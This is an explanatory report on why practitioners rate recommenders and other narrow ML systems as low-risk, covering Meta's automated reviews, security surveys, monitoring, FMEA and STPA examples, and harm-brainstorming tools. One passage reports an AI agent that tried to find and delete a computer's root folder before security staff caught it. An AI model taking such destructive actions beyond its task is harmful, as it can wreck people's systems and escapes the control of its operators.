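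Triage makes sense when reviewers are scarce. Suppose a company makes 1,000 product changes a month, 20 of which would do serious harm, and its reviewers have time to examine 100. If they chose at random, they would examine about two of the harmful changes. If they instead used the form to choose 100 changes, and those included 15 of the harmful ones, they would examine more than seven times as many harmful changes for the same work.

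The other five harmful changes are among the 900 rated low-risk. That is one in 180, so an engineer who calls any one of the 900 low-risk will nearly always be right. But those five are a quarter of the month's harmful changes, and they reach users without a specialist's review.

If the form covers only how badly one error could hurt someone, it measures per-decision harm, and a video ranker will get a low rating however many people use it. Adding a question about the number of users would bring aggregate harm into the rating.

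Reviewers can also check a random sample of the low-rated changes. A sample of ten a month would have about a 5% chance of including at least one of the five harmful changes. A sample of ninety would have a 41% chance but would nearly double the reviewers' work.

### Meta's automated reviews

In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. For years, human reviewers had done almost all of this work, considering whether a new feature could violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. According to internal documents NPR obtained, the plan also covered critical updates to Meta's algorithms.

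TipRanks' *Meta plans to automate many of product risk assessments, NPR reports* describes a new procedure in which a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and receives an "instant decision" that lists risks identified by AI and requirements the product must meet before launch. Previously, the team could not release an update until risk assessors had approved it. NPR reported that people still review some projects under the new procedure, such as those with new kinds of risk, but that the product team decides whether to ask for that review.

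Meta said that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for new and complex issues. If that is true and automation reaches the planned 90%, Meta must regard about nine in ten of its risk decisions as low-risk. Yet the documents also covered sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Both accounts can be true, because most changes in a sensitive area may be minor, such as rewording a button. But changing one ranking weight can also look minor and yet reorder the feeds of billions of people, so the questionnaire has to separate changes like that from those that really are minor.

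NPR quoted the objection that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts. They also have a reason not to request a review that could delay their launch. The recommender engineers in Yan's study could similarly decide whether to follow advice from fairness teams, but those teams had at least looked at the product.

The plan made an exception for the European Union because its legal requirements are stricter, according to heise online's *Internal documents*. The same update might therefore get more human review in the EU than in the United States, even if teams judge it equally risky in both places.

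In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk review organisation and told staff that automation had reduced the need for those jobs. The cuts don't show that the reviews got worse. Software can apply a privacy rule the same way to every product, while a tired reviewer with a long queue may miss something. To compare the two, people would have to re-examine a random sample of the automated approvals and count how many they would have rejected.

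### Protection against attack

The link between how teams judge risk and what they do is best documented in machine learning security, which protects models from people who try to feed them misleading inputs, corrupt their training data, copy them or extract private information. The main studies date from 2020 to 2023, so they describe attitudes from several years ago.

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning*. All 28 said that the security of their AI systems mattered to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said that they lacked the right tools (the paper's introduction gives 25 of 28). One security analyst thought attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" and was far more worried about fraudulent emails and ordinary malware. Most of the organisations were in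 fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government, where concern about security is probably higher than usual.

*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) also found that doubts about attackers were common among the 15 practitioners it studied, most of them at small European companies. Seven doubted that attackers had the motive or ability to target their systems. One, who worked on medical software, could not see what anyone would gain by fooling the model. Four said the threat was someone else's responsibility, such as a client's or another team's.

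Another participant's product let users upload pictures. He was not really concerned about abuse because the company had not seen much of it yet, which is a good reason only if the company would have noticed the abuse.

Some systems had protection even when their risk was rated low. Nine of the 15 believed that techniques they already used would work as defences. Some had people checking the model's work for reasons unrelated to security, and these checks also make an attack harder.

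Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. Most built narrow systems for forecasting sales, valuing property, analysing online advertising or recommending products. The team did not mention security when recruiting, to avoid attracting only people who cared about it.

Nearly half of the participants had not heard of attacks designed for machine learning models. Only one had ever put a defence in place, only one had tested a model for vulnerability to such attacks before release, and none monitored for them.

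Many of them tested carefully for other problems. One invited colleagues to give his model any input they could think of and offered a treat to anyone who broke it. Such testing can find mistakes that ordinary users would run into, but it is less likely to find weaknesses that a skilled attacker would exploit. Another participant, who worked on predictions and product recommendations in banking, was not very concerned because the security team would be the first line of defence. Mink and colleagues point out that ordinary security cannot stop a dishonest client from misusing access that the company has granted.

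Most of these practitioners had never examined the risk, and the result was much the same as if they had rated it low. When the interviewers explained the threats, several participants wanted to learn more, while others still thought that security was outside their field.

More recent evidence suggests that responsibility remains divided. In *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025) surveyed 414 managers, developers, testers, researchers and others from 43 countries in August and September 2024. Managers and requirements analysts, who work out what a product must do, often led the risk assessments. Security and privacy staff concentrated on traditional measures such as encryption and access controls.

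Software testers and security staff were also less familiar than others with most principles of AI ethics, apart from data protection and privacy. If a manager rates a ranker as low-risk, the testers may not know enough to question the rating. The survey did not measure whether this happens, and it covered AI in general, not narrow systems.

### What developers write down

A model card is a short document that developers publish with a model, where they can record what the model is for and how it might fail. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Only 64,116, or 14%, had a section related to risk. In a 2022 collection, the share was 17%.

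About 85% of the risk sections contained nothing substantial, usually because the developer had left the website's template unfilled. The other 9,668 cards, about 2% of all cards, listed at least one risk, but many repeated text from other cards.

The team used a language model to extract and sort the risks, and checked samples of the output by hand. The team then compared the risks with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Some of the largest differences were in these categories.

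| Type of risk or harm | Developers' cards | Researchers' list | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the risks developers named were bias and toxic content (44%) or technical failures and limitations (37%). Together, these categories account for about half of the recorded incidents. But developers can find many of these problems by testing the model on its own, and they wrote much less about what people might do with it. A team that described an ad ranker this way might record that it predicts clicks poorly for new products but not mention that scammers will buy ads.

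The comparison is weak evidence about recommenders, since 62% of the models on Hugging Face were language models and companies seldom publish the rankers they use in their products. A blank risk section is also hard to interpret, because the developer may have thought the model harmless, not known what to write or been in a hurry. Many models are small variations on an existing one, so copying its risk section can be reasonable. The incident figures also reflect the database's reliance on news reports.

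### Monitoring and complaints

Once a model is live, a team can discover that the model's low risk rating was wrong, but only if it looks for the right signs. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) points out that machine learning systems fail silently, by making wrong decisions rather than crashing.

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, of whom 77% said they monitored their live machine learning systems and 23% said they did not. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which the team cites, found that most live models had no monitoring. Both results could be right, because someone who monitors one important model may leave several others unmonitored.

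A third survey also suggests that monitoring is a common weakness. In the Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety's *The State of Production ML in 2025* (2025), 42% of respondents named monitoring a model's performance as a challenge, the most common answer. While the survey was still open, the institute gave an early estimate that about 40% of organisations had no monitoring for their machine learning.

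The institute received 135 responses between 31 August and 1 December 2025, but not everyone answered every question. It warns in its *State of Production ML reports* that respondents chose to take part, so the results do not show how common a practice is across the industry.

More encouragingly, the share of respondents to the same survey who reported an AI risk and governance team doubled in a year. It rose by 21 percentage points, which implies a change from roughly a fifth to two-fifths. Some of the increase may only reflect who answered, since the previous year's survey had 177 responses, from a different group of volunteers.

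Naveed's results also show how a low rating could last. About three-quarters of the people who monitored their systems had met problems in live use, compared with about half of the 20 or so who did not. Perhaps the unmonitored systems were simpler and failed less often, or perhaps nobody noticed their failures. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a team that missed its system's failures would have no evidence that its low rating was wrong.

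Monitoring can also measure the wrong things. The practitioners in Naveed's survey mostly tracked accuracy, response times, use of computing resources and changes in the incoming data, and monitored fairness and privacy far less often. One described recommendation engines crashing under the load of Black Friday sales. An engineer would see that crash on a dashboard within minutes, but the same dashboard could show no problems while the recommendations harmed people.

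Teams that do not monitor for harm depend on users to report it, and 9% of respondents in Naveed's survey relied on user feedback as their monitoring method. This works well for problems users notice, such as a frozen screen, but badly when someone is never shown a job advertisement and so doesn't know to report it.

A low rating might also affect how staff handle complaints. Suppose a user writes that her feed keeps showing extreme diet videos. A support worker who regards the feed as harmless may close the case after telling her to press "not interested". Even if 50,000 people send the same complaint, each case may look minor unless someone counts them. None of these surveys tested whether a product's risk rating changes how staff respond to complaints.

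Even teams that notice a problem may be slow to fix it. About 40% of Naveed's respondents needed three days or more to find and fix one, which is a long time if a feed with a billion users is doing harm.

### The cost of checking too much

Giving every product a full review could catch harm that companies may miss because of low ratings, but it would take a lot of work. Suppose a full review takes two working days at the company that makes 1,000 changes a month. Reviewing the 100 riskiest changes would take 200 days and uncover 15 harmful ones, or about one for every 13 days of work. Reviewing the other 900 would take 1,800 days and uncover five, or one for every 360 days.

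The extra work might be worthwhile if those five changes would hurt millions of people. If not, the same staff could probably prevent more harm by investigating complaints or studying the effects of rankers already in use. If the company hired nobody new, each review would get a tenth of the time, so reviewers might miss some of the 15 changes they would otherwise have caught. Useful changes, including a better filter for scam ads, would also have to wait.

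About a third of Naveed's respondents answered a question about the difficulties of monitoring, and the most common theme was extra work and expense. Some also reported alert fatigue, in which people receive so many false alarms that they stop paying attention. Adding alarms to a harmless system can therefore make people more likely to miss a real problem elsewhere.

Protecting a model against attack can make it less accurate. Some of Mink's participants would have accepted this loss of accuracy if the threat were serious enough, but one said that a bank would not, because it would lose money. A less accurate fraud detector could also block more of customers' legitimate payments.

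Practitioners also have good reasons for many low ratings. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners how relevant several kinds of attack were to their work. The most common reason they gave for not worrying about someone corrupting their training data, mentioned 14 times, was that outsiders could not reach the data. One respondent's company used data from clinical studies that it ran itself. A team like that can sensibly spend its time on other risks.

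### Does the low rating cause the neglect?

Grosse's survey comes closest to testing whether people who see less risk also do less about it. The same respondents rated how likely an attack on their AI systems was in the next 12 months and reported which protective measures their organisation had, such as documentation or an incident response plan. About half thought an attack was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17% thought it likely or very likely.

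The number of measures, from zero to seven, was linked to how likely people thought an attack was, presumably because those who expected one took more precautions. It was also linked to whether they had already experienced an attack and to how advanced their organisation's use of machine learning was, but not to the organisation's size.

The evidence for the first link is modest. If perceived risk and the number of precautions were unrelated, a link at least this strong would appear by chance about 1.3% of the time (p = 0.013). That falls below the usual 5% threshold. But Grosse and colleagues tested four possible influences on the number of precautions, and a strict correction for four tests lowers the threshold to 1.25%, which puts this result slightly above it.

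The ratings contain some noise. The survey included an invented threat as a check. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real threats, but some still reported high concern about it.

A survey at one point in time also cannot show whether the worry or the planning came first. Fear of attack may lead a company to write an incident plan, but a company with a good plan may also discover more attacks and become more worried.

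Mink's interviews suggest other causes. One participant said that short deadlines left no time or energy for defences. Another estimated that enough specialists would cost millions of dollars a year. Nobody knew of a ready-made tool, and often nobody was responsible for the problem. One participant said, "It's not my problem, actually", and called it the security programmer's job. A team in this position might neglect security even if it considered the risk high.

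A low risk rating can lead a team to neglect the work of managing risk, but a lack of time for that work can also lead to a low rating. If answering "high" on a form adds two weeks of review, a team with a deadline next Friday has a reason to answer "low", and it can convince itself that the risk really is low.

One of Mink's participants shows how hard it is to separate these causes. He worked in defence, saw attacks regularly and took them seriously, and his team insisted on precautions that clients had not requested. His experience of the threat may explain this, but he was also the only participant who had help from colleagues specialising in machine learning security.

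Companies that use triage could run a better test. Suppose every product scoring 50 or more on a risk form gets a full review. Products that score 49 and 51 should be about equally risky, so if those just below 50 later cause more harm, the missing review is the likely reason. Researchers would first need to check for unusually many scores just below 50, which would suggest that teams had adjusted their answers to avoid a review.

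Because Meta kept human review in the EU, researchers could also compare how often updates caused problems there and elsewhere, before and after the change. If problems increased more outside the EU, automation could be the cause, although differences in law and in the products would complicate the result. Either test would need internal records of which products people reviewed and what happened after launch.

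## What leads practitioners to revise a low-risk judgment?

Practitioners find more possible harms when they consider who will use a system and what will happen to those people, not just how the system could fail. Trials have produced this shift in about an hour. But the trials did not measure whether any product became safer, and the best-documented change to a product followed a lawsuit.

### How risk specialists look for harm

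*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people at six companies, held between June and August 2022. All assessed, managed or researched the social and ethical risks of machine learning, including those of recommenders. Only two were engineers, and the rest were researchers, managers, and analysts or advisers. The study therefore mainly shows how people question low ratings rather than how engineers arrive at them.

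The interviewees had no shared definition of risk. Most described it as harm to users or society, while others looked for breaches of their company's published AI principles or of human rights. One product manager said that sociologists start from harm, whereas engineers "often think of it in the failure perspective". This was one person's impression, but it could explain many low ratings, because someone who looks only for failures will find nothing wrong with a ranker that correctly predicts clicks.

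The specialists usually began by listing possible harms, using research on similar products and imagined best and worst cases. Engineers and computer scientists also ran tests, for example to compare a model's performance for different groups, but these could not detect diffuse or long-term effects. After launch, the interviewees had no rigorous way to find the remaining risks unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported them.

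Four of the six companies had formal ethics review teams or programmes. Rismani and colleagues found that adoption is uneven where such review is optional. A team that considers its product low-risk has little reason to volunteer for review, so reviewers may never see the products whose low ratings most need checking.

### Scoring the failures of an ad ranker

Rismani's team also asked the interviewees about two methods from safety engineering. The older one, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), has long been used in projects such as the space shuttle. A team using FMEA lists everything a system must do and the ways each function could go wrong. It scores each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. It then multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number" and starts with the failure that has the highest number.

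The following invented scores are for an ad ranker.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outage stops all ads | 6 | 3 | 1 | 18 |
| Well-paid job ads go mostly to men | 7 | 6 | 9 | 378 |
| The same skew, if only damage to the product counts | 2 | 6 | 9 | 108 |

The outage gets a 1 for detection because an alarm goes off within seconds. The skewed job ads get a 9 because the click figures look normal and a woman who never sees an ad cannot complain about it. According to Quality Magazine, companies that set limits typically require action on numbers above 100 and suggest it for those above 36. Under those limits, the team must act on the job ads but not on the outage.

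A team that counts only damage to the product might give the skew a severity of 2, which reduces the total from 378 to 108. If it also thought the skew slightly easier to detect and scored that 8, the total would be 96 and action would become optional, even though the same women would still miss the same ads. Rismani's interviewees saw this difficulty and asked how far they should protect the company's interests rather than those of users or society. ASQ, a professional body for quality specialists, defines failures as errors or defects, "especially those that affect the customer". An ad platform's paying customer is the advertiser, so a team could easily overlook the jobseeker.

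The formula also has no separate term for the number of people affected. The occurrence score can partly make up for this, depending on how the team counts. A University of Idaho handout includes one scale that gives a 1 to a failure occurring once in a million events, and another that gives a 10 to a failure occurring once a day. The imaginary video app described earlier seriously hurt one viewer for every ten million recommendations, or a thousand people a day. That failure would score 1 on the first scale and 10 on the second, because counting by recommendation roughly measures per-decision harm, while counting by day is closer to measuring aggregate harm.

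Multiplying the scores is also a problem because the scores only rank failures. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. A rare, easily detected failure that could kill someone might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a common annoyance that is harder to detect scores 3 × 6 × 6 = 108. Quality Magazine warns that people who start with the highest numbers are likely to choose the wrong issues.

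Sources disagree about the direction of the detection scale. O'Reilly's *Appendix 9*, a scoring table from a book on process improvement, gives a 1 to failures that a team can always detect and a 10 to those it never can. Rismani and colleagues describe a scale that runs from least to most likely to be detected. On that scale, the outage would score 6 × 3 × 10 = 180 and the skewed job ads 7 × 6 × 2 = 84, so the team would deal with the outage first. Rismani and colleagues probably reversed the scale by mistake, because they also say that a higher total means a higher risk.

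### Harm when every part works

The other method, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), can find dangers that don't involve a failure. *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2024) explains the theory behind it. Accidents can result from the way parts interact even if each part works, and a system can be reliable but unsafe.

An STPA begins with the losses that people want to prevent. For a video recommender, one such loss might be damage to a viewer's health. The team then maps who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives.

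| Controller | Control action | What it controls | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking model | Orders the videos | What the viewer sees | Clicks, watch time, skips |
| Engineers | Set the weights and release new versions | Ranking model | A/B tests, dashboards |
| Managers | Set targets | Engineers' priorities | Engagement reports |

For each control action, the team asks when it would be dangerous to take it, omit it, mistime it, stop it too soon or continue it too long. Suppose a 15-year-old watches a video about dieting to the end. The ranker recommends another, and then more extreme ones. Within two weeks they fill most of her feed, and she has started skipping meals. The unsafe action is continuing to recommend dieting videos to a viewer they are harming.

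No component has failed. The candidate generator found videos on a topic she watches, the ranking model correctly predicted that she would watch them, and the log recorded that she did. If engineers ran an A/B test, it may have correctly shown a rise in watch time.

The last step of STPA is to look for the causes of the unsafe action. Watch time looks the same whether a video helps the viewer or makes her ill, so neither the model nor the engineers get a signal to stop. The team could add feedback by asking a sample of viewers how their feeds affect them, or limit how many dieting videos a teenager sees in a row.

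An FMEA could also find this problem if the team listed "recommend videos without harming the viewer" as one of the ranker's functions. A team that listed only "predict watch time" would probably miss it.

STPA does not estimate how likely a harm is, which is useful when nobody knows the probability. This difficulty was common among the specialists Rismani's team interviewed, one of whom said that you often can't tell whether a future risk is "10% likely, 90% likely". But without an estimate of likelihood, the dieting example shows only how the feed could hurt someone, not how often it does. An STPA can show that a team had no good basis for a low rating without showing that the risk is high.

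Risk ratings can also become outdated. According to Delfos and colleagues, systems tend to become less safe as their surroundings change and safety measures weaken. They interviewed 12 Dutch professionals who worked with machine learning in the public sector, and the interviewees did not mention this tendency when describing risks. A video ranker might deserve a low rating when it launches with adult users but need a new rating after a million teenagers join.

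### First reactions to the two methods

The interviewer spent only about five minutes explaining each method to Rismani's interviewees, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. The interviewees then had about ten minutes to discuss each method and consider how it might apply to a system they had assessed.

The practitioners strongly agreed that both System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) would give their work a useful structure. They liked that STPA starts with the people affected, and noted that FMEA has no systematic way to consider how people interact with a system. Many thought company culture would make the methods hard to adopt. One product manager called them "so far from where our engineering culture is at" and said that involving engineers would require very different incentives. STPA seemed to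 need more training because fewer people knew anything like it.

These were first impressions, and nobody carried out a full analysis, so the study can't show that either method would change a rating. Rismani and colleagues also cite an eight-participant interview study by Martelaro and colleagues, which concluded that existing hazard analysis tools cannot readily support machine learning.

### Tools that prompt developers to imagine harm

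*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that warns developers about possible harms while they write prompts for a language model. The tool displays reports of related AI incidents beside the prompt and suggests how people might use the product, whom it might affect and how it might hurt them.

The trial involved 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Each participant first listed possible harms from an email summariser without help. They then examined a program that detects toxic text, using the full tool, a simpler version or a document that combined existing guidance. The researchers assigned these aids at random, subject to people's availability. Finally, everyone listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

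People who had used the full tool listed an average of 2.4 more harms in the last task than in the first, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. The document made almost no difference. However, seven raters who did not know which aid anyone had used judged the later harms to be, on average, about as likely and severe as the earlier ones. The raters agreed only slightly with one another, so this is a weak test of quality.

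At first, most people looked for harm by starting with how the feature could fail, for example by writing a wrong summary, which fits the product manager's remark about engineers. Afterwards, more of them started with the people who would use it. All three aids, including the document, encouraged this change. One participant said, "I have never envisioned harm before."

Several participants complained that the tool described problems without saying what to do about them, and one said this made them anxious. The last task came soon after the training, so the trial can't show whether the new habits lasted. The researchers supplied the example products, so participants had nothing of their own to fix.

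Similar tools differ mainly in where their examples come from. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes one that generates possible harms for the different people a system affects. *RiskLens* (2026), which uses past incidents to evaluate AI risks, describes two others. BLIP collects undesirable effects of technology from online articles, and ExploreGen suggests possible uses and classifies them by the AI Act's risk levels. An engineer who relied on those levels might never question a video feed, because the Act puts most feeds in the lowest class.

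Some newer tools cover one part of the work. *Privy* (2025) helps people identify privacy risks in ideas for consumer AI products. The tool in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) instructs a language model to suggest specific harms, such as rating CVs with non-English names lower, and to avoid vague phrases like "creates bias".

In a preliminary study for *RiskRAG* (2025), 50 AI developers compared automatically generated risk reports with the risk sections of existing model cards. The generated reports did better on every measure. But the study tested only what developers thought of the reports, so it doesn't show whether the reports would lead them to change their products.

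### Stories about a developer's own product

People who volunteer to test such tools may already care about harm. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, where "RAI" stands for responsible AI, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to reach people who don't. They first observed one technology organisation from April to November 2023. Its governance team offered templates, training and coaching, but data scientists mostly ignored these resources. When asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately replied, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project."

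Nahar's team then built a program that takes a description of a product and writes short fictional stories about harm the product could cause. The program looks for people whom developers tend to forget. For a film recommender, these might include producers whose income depends on how the system ranks their films. The program then rewrites the stories to make them concrete and surprising, and selects the most severe.

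In the trial, 29 practitioners examined their own projects for possible harms. Nahar and colleagues advertised the trial as a general study of machine learning evaluation to avoid attracting mainly enthusiasts. Everyone did the first task without stories. For the second, some read these "sticky" stories and others read ordinary stories of similar length generated by a language model.

| Group | Time on first task | Time on second task | New kinds of harm in second task |
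|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories | 7.5 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 0.3 |
| Sticky stories | 5.4 minutes | 16.6 minutes | 1.4 |

Several people changed their opinions. A participant who worked on code generation said at first that its societal harms were "very low", spent two minutes on the first task and listed nothing. After reading the stories, this person still found one implausible, but accepted that a model could work better for code written by English speakers. Five participants were already committed to responsible AI, and the stories made little difference to them.

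The sticky stories made people think for longer, but the trial did not test whether their judgments became more accurate. Someone who reads two frightening stories chosen for their severity might overestimate the risk. In a separate evaluation, the stories were also slightly less relevant than ordinary ones because some were too dramatic.

Stories about a person's own product may be more persuasive than general warnings. Field's short readings about technology barely changed anyone's answers. But about half of the researchers who replied to Gates's follow-up said their conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

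### Incidents, complaints, colleagues and regulators

Most practitioners will never take part in such a trial, so something else has to make them reconsider. A public incident could do so, but people can easily decide that someone else's accident has nothing to do with them. Nahar and colleagues suspect that repeated headlines about race and gender bias led data scientists to overlook other harms, such as privacy violations. In the Farsight trial, participants rated the incident reports lower than the tool's other features, partly because the reports seemed irrelevant to the product.

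Practitioners find an incident harder to dismiss when it affects their own systems. In Grosse's survey, people who had experienced an attack on their AI systems reported more security precautions. But a company could fix the specific fault behind an incident without changing its opinion of the whole system.

User complaints at least concern the team's own product, but users can only complain about harms they notice. Staff also have to recognise a complaint as evidence of harm. The product managers in Holstein's study had sometimes seen fairness problems but did not think of them as fairness problems until an interviewer asked again.

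Colleagues from another discipline can raise a problem before it harms users. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. One developer's cybersecurity colleagues noticed that an agent was trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains all its other folders. In the *AI LEGO* (2025) trial, a product manager and a designer likewise each checked a developer's draft plan for harms.

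Lee and colleagues found that developers of AI agents treated risks as more urgent when they threatened an agent's performance, its adoption by users, the safety of live systems or the needs of clients. The developers gave lower priority to broader effects, such as lost jobs and users' privacy. Agents aren't narrow systems, but the recommender engineers in Yan's study also prioritized keeping the product running. A colleague who warns that a ranker will drive advertisers away may therefore get a faster response than one who warns that it makes teenagers unhappy.

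Persuading the engineers may not be enough to get a risk addressed. Some of Rismani's interviewees could identify a risk but had no power to make a product team act on it. They also said that some solutions take months or years.

A regulator can demand action whether or not the team agrees. In the organisation that Nahar's team observed, one developer said she would use the risk templates only if she had to. But another team filled them in after finishing the work, to show clients its compliance. A legal duty to assess risk could produce the same kind of paperwork. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises an argument that impact assessments need an outside body with the power to make developers change their systems. The Digital Services Act gives the European Commission some such power over the largest platforms and requires yearly audits.

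No study described here compares these triggers directly. To compare them, researchers would need to know how many incidents, complaints and warnings a company received, and how often each type led it to change a rating.

### Changed opinions and changed products

Of the trials described here, only the one with sticky stories followed up on participants' work afterwards. After two months, Nahar and colleagues contacted 25 of the 29 participants, and nine replied. All six respondents who had read sticky stories reported changes to their work, such as recruiting more diverse people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. One said their team had updated its terms and conditions. None of the three who had read ordinary stories reported a concrete change to a product.

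These results are encouraging, but nobody checked the products, and people who had changed something may have been more likely to reply. Some of the changes could also leave users no better off. New terms and conditions, for example, might reduce the company's legal risk without preventing any harm.

A company could test the effect of the stories by giving them to a random half of its ranking teams. After six months, it could compare how many changes each half had made to its rankers and how many harms users had reported. Counting only the new entries in a risk register would not be enough, because a team can record a harm and launch anyway.

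A product can change without such persuasion. Meta built a correction to its housing ads to settle a government lawsuit, and its engineers could have built and run the correction while still believing that the original system was low-risk.
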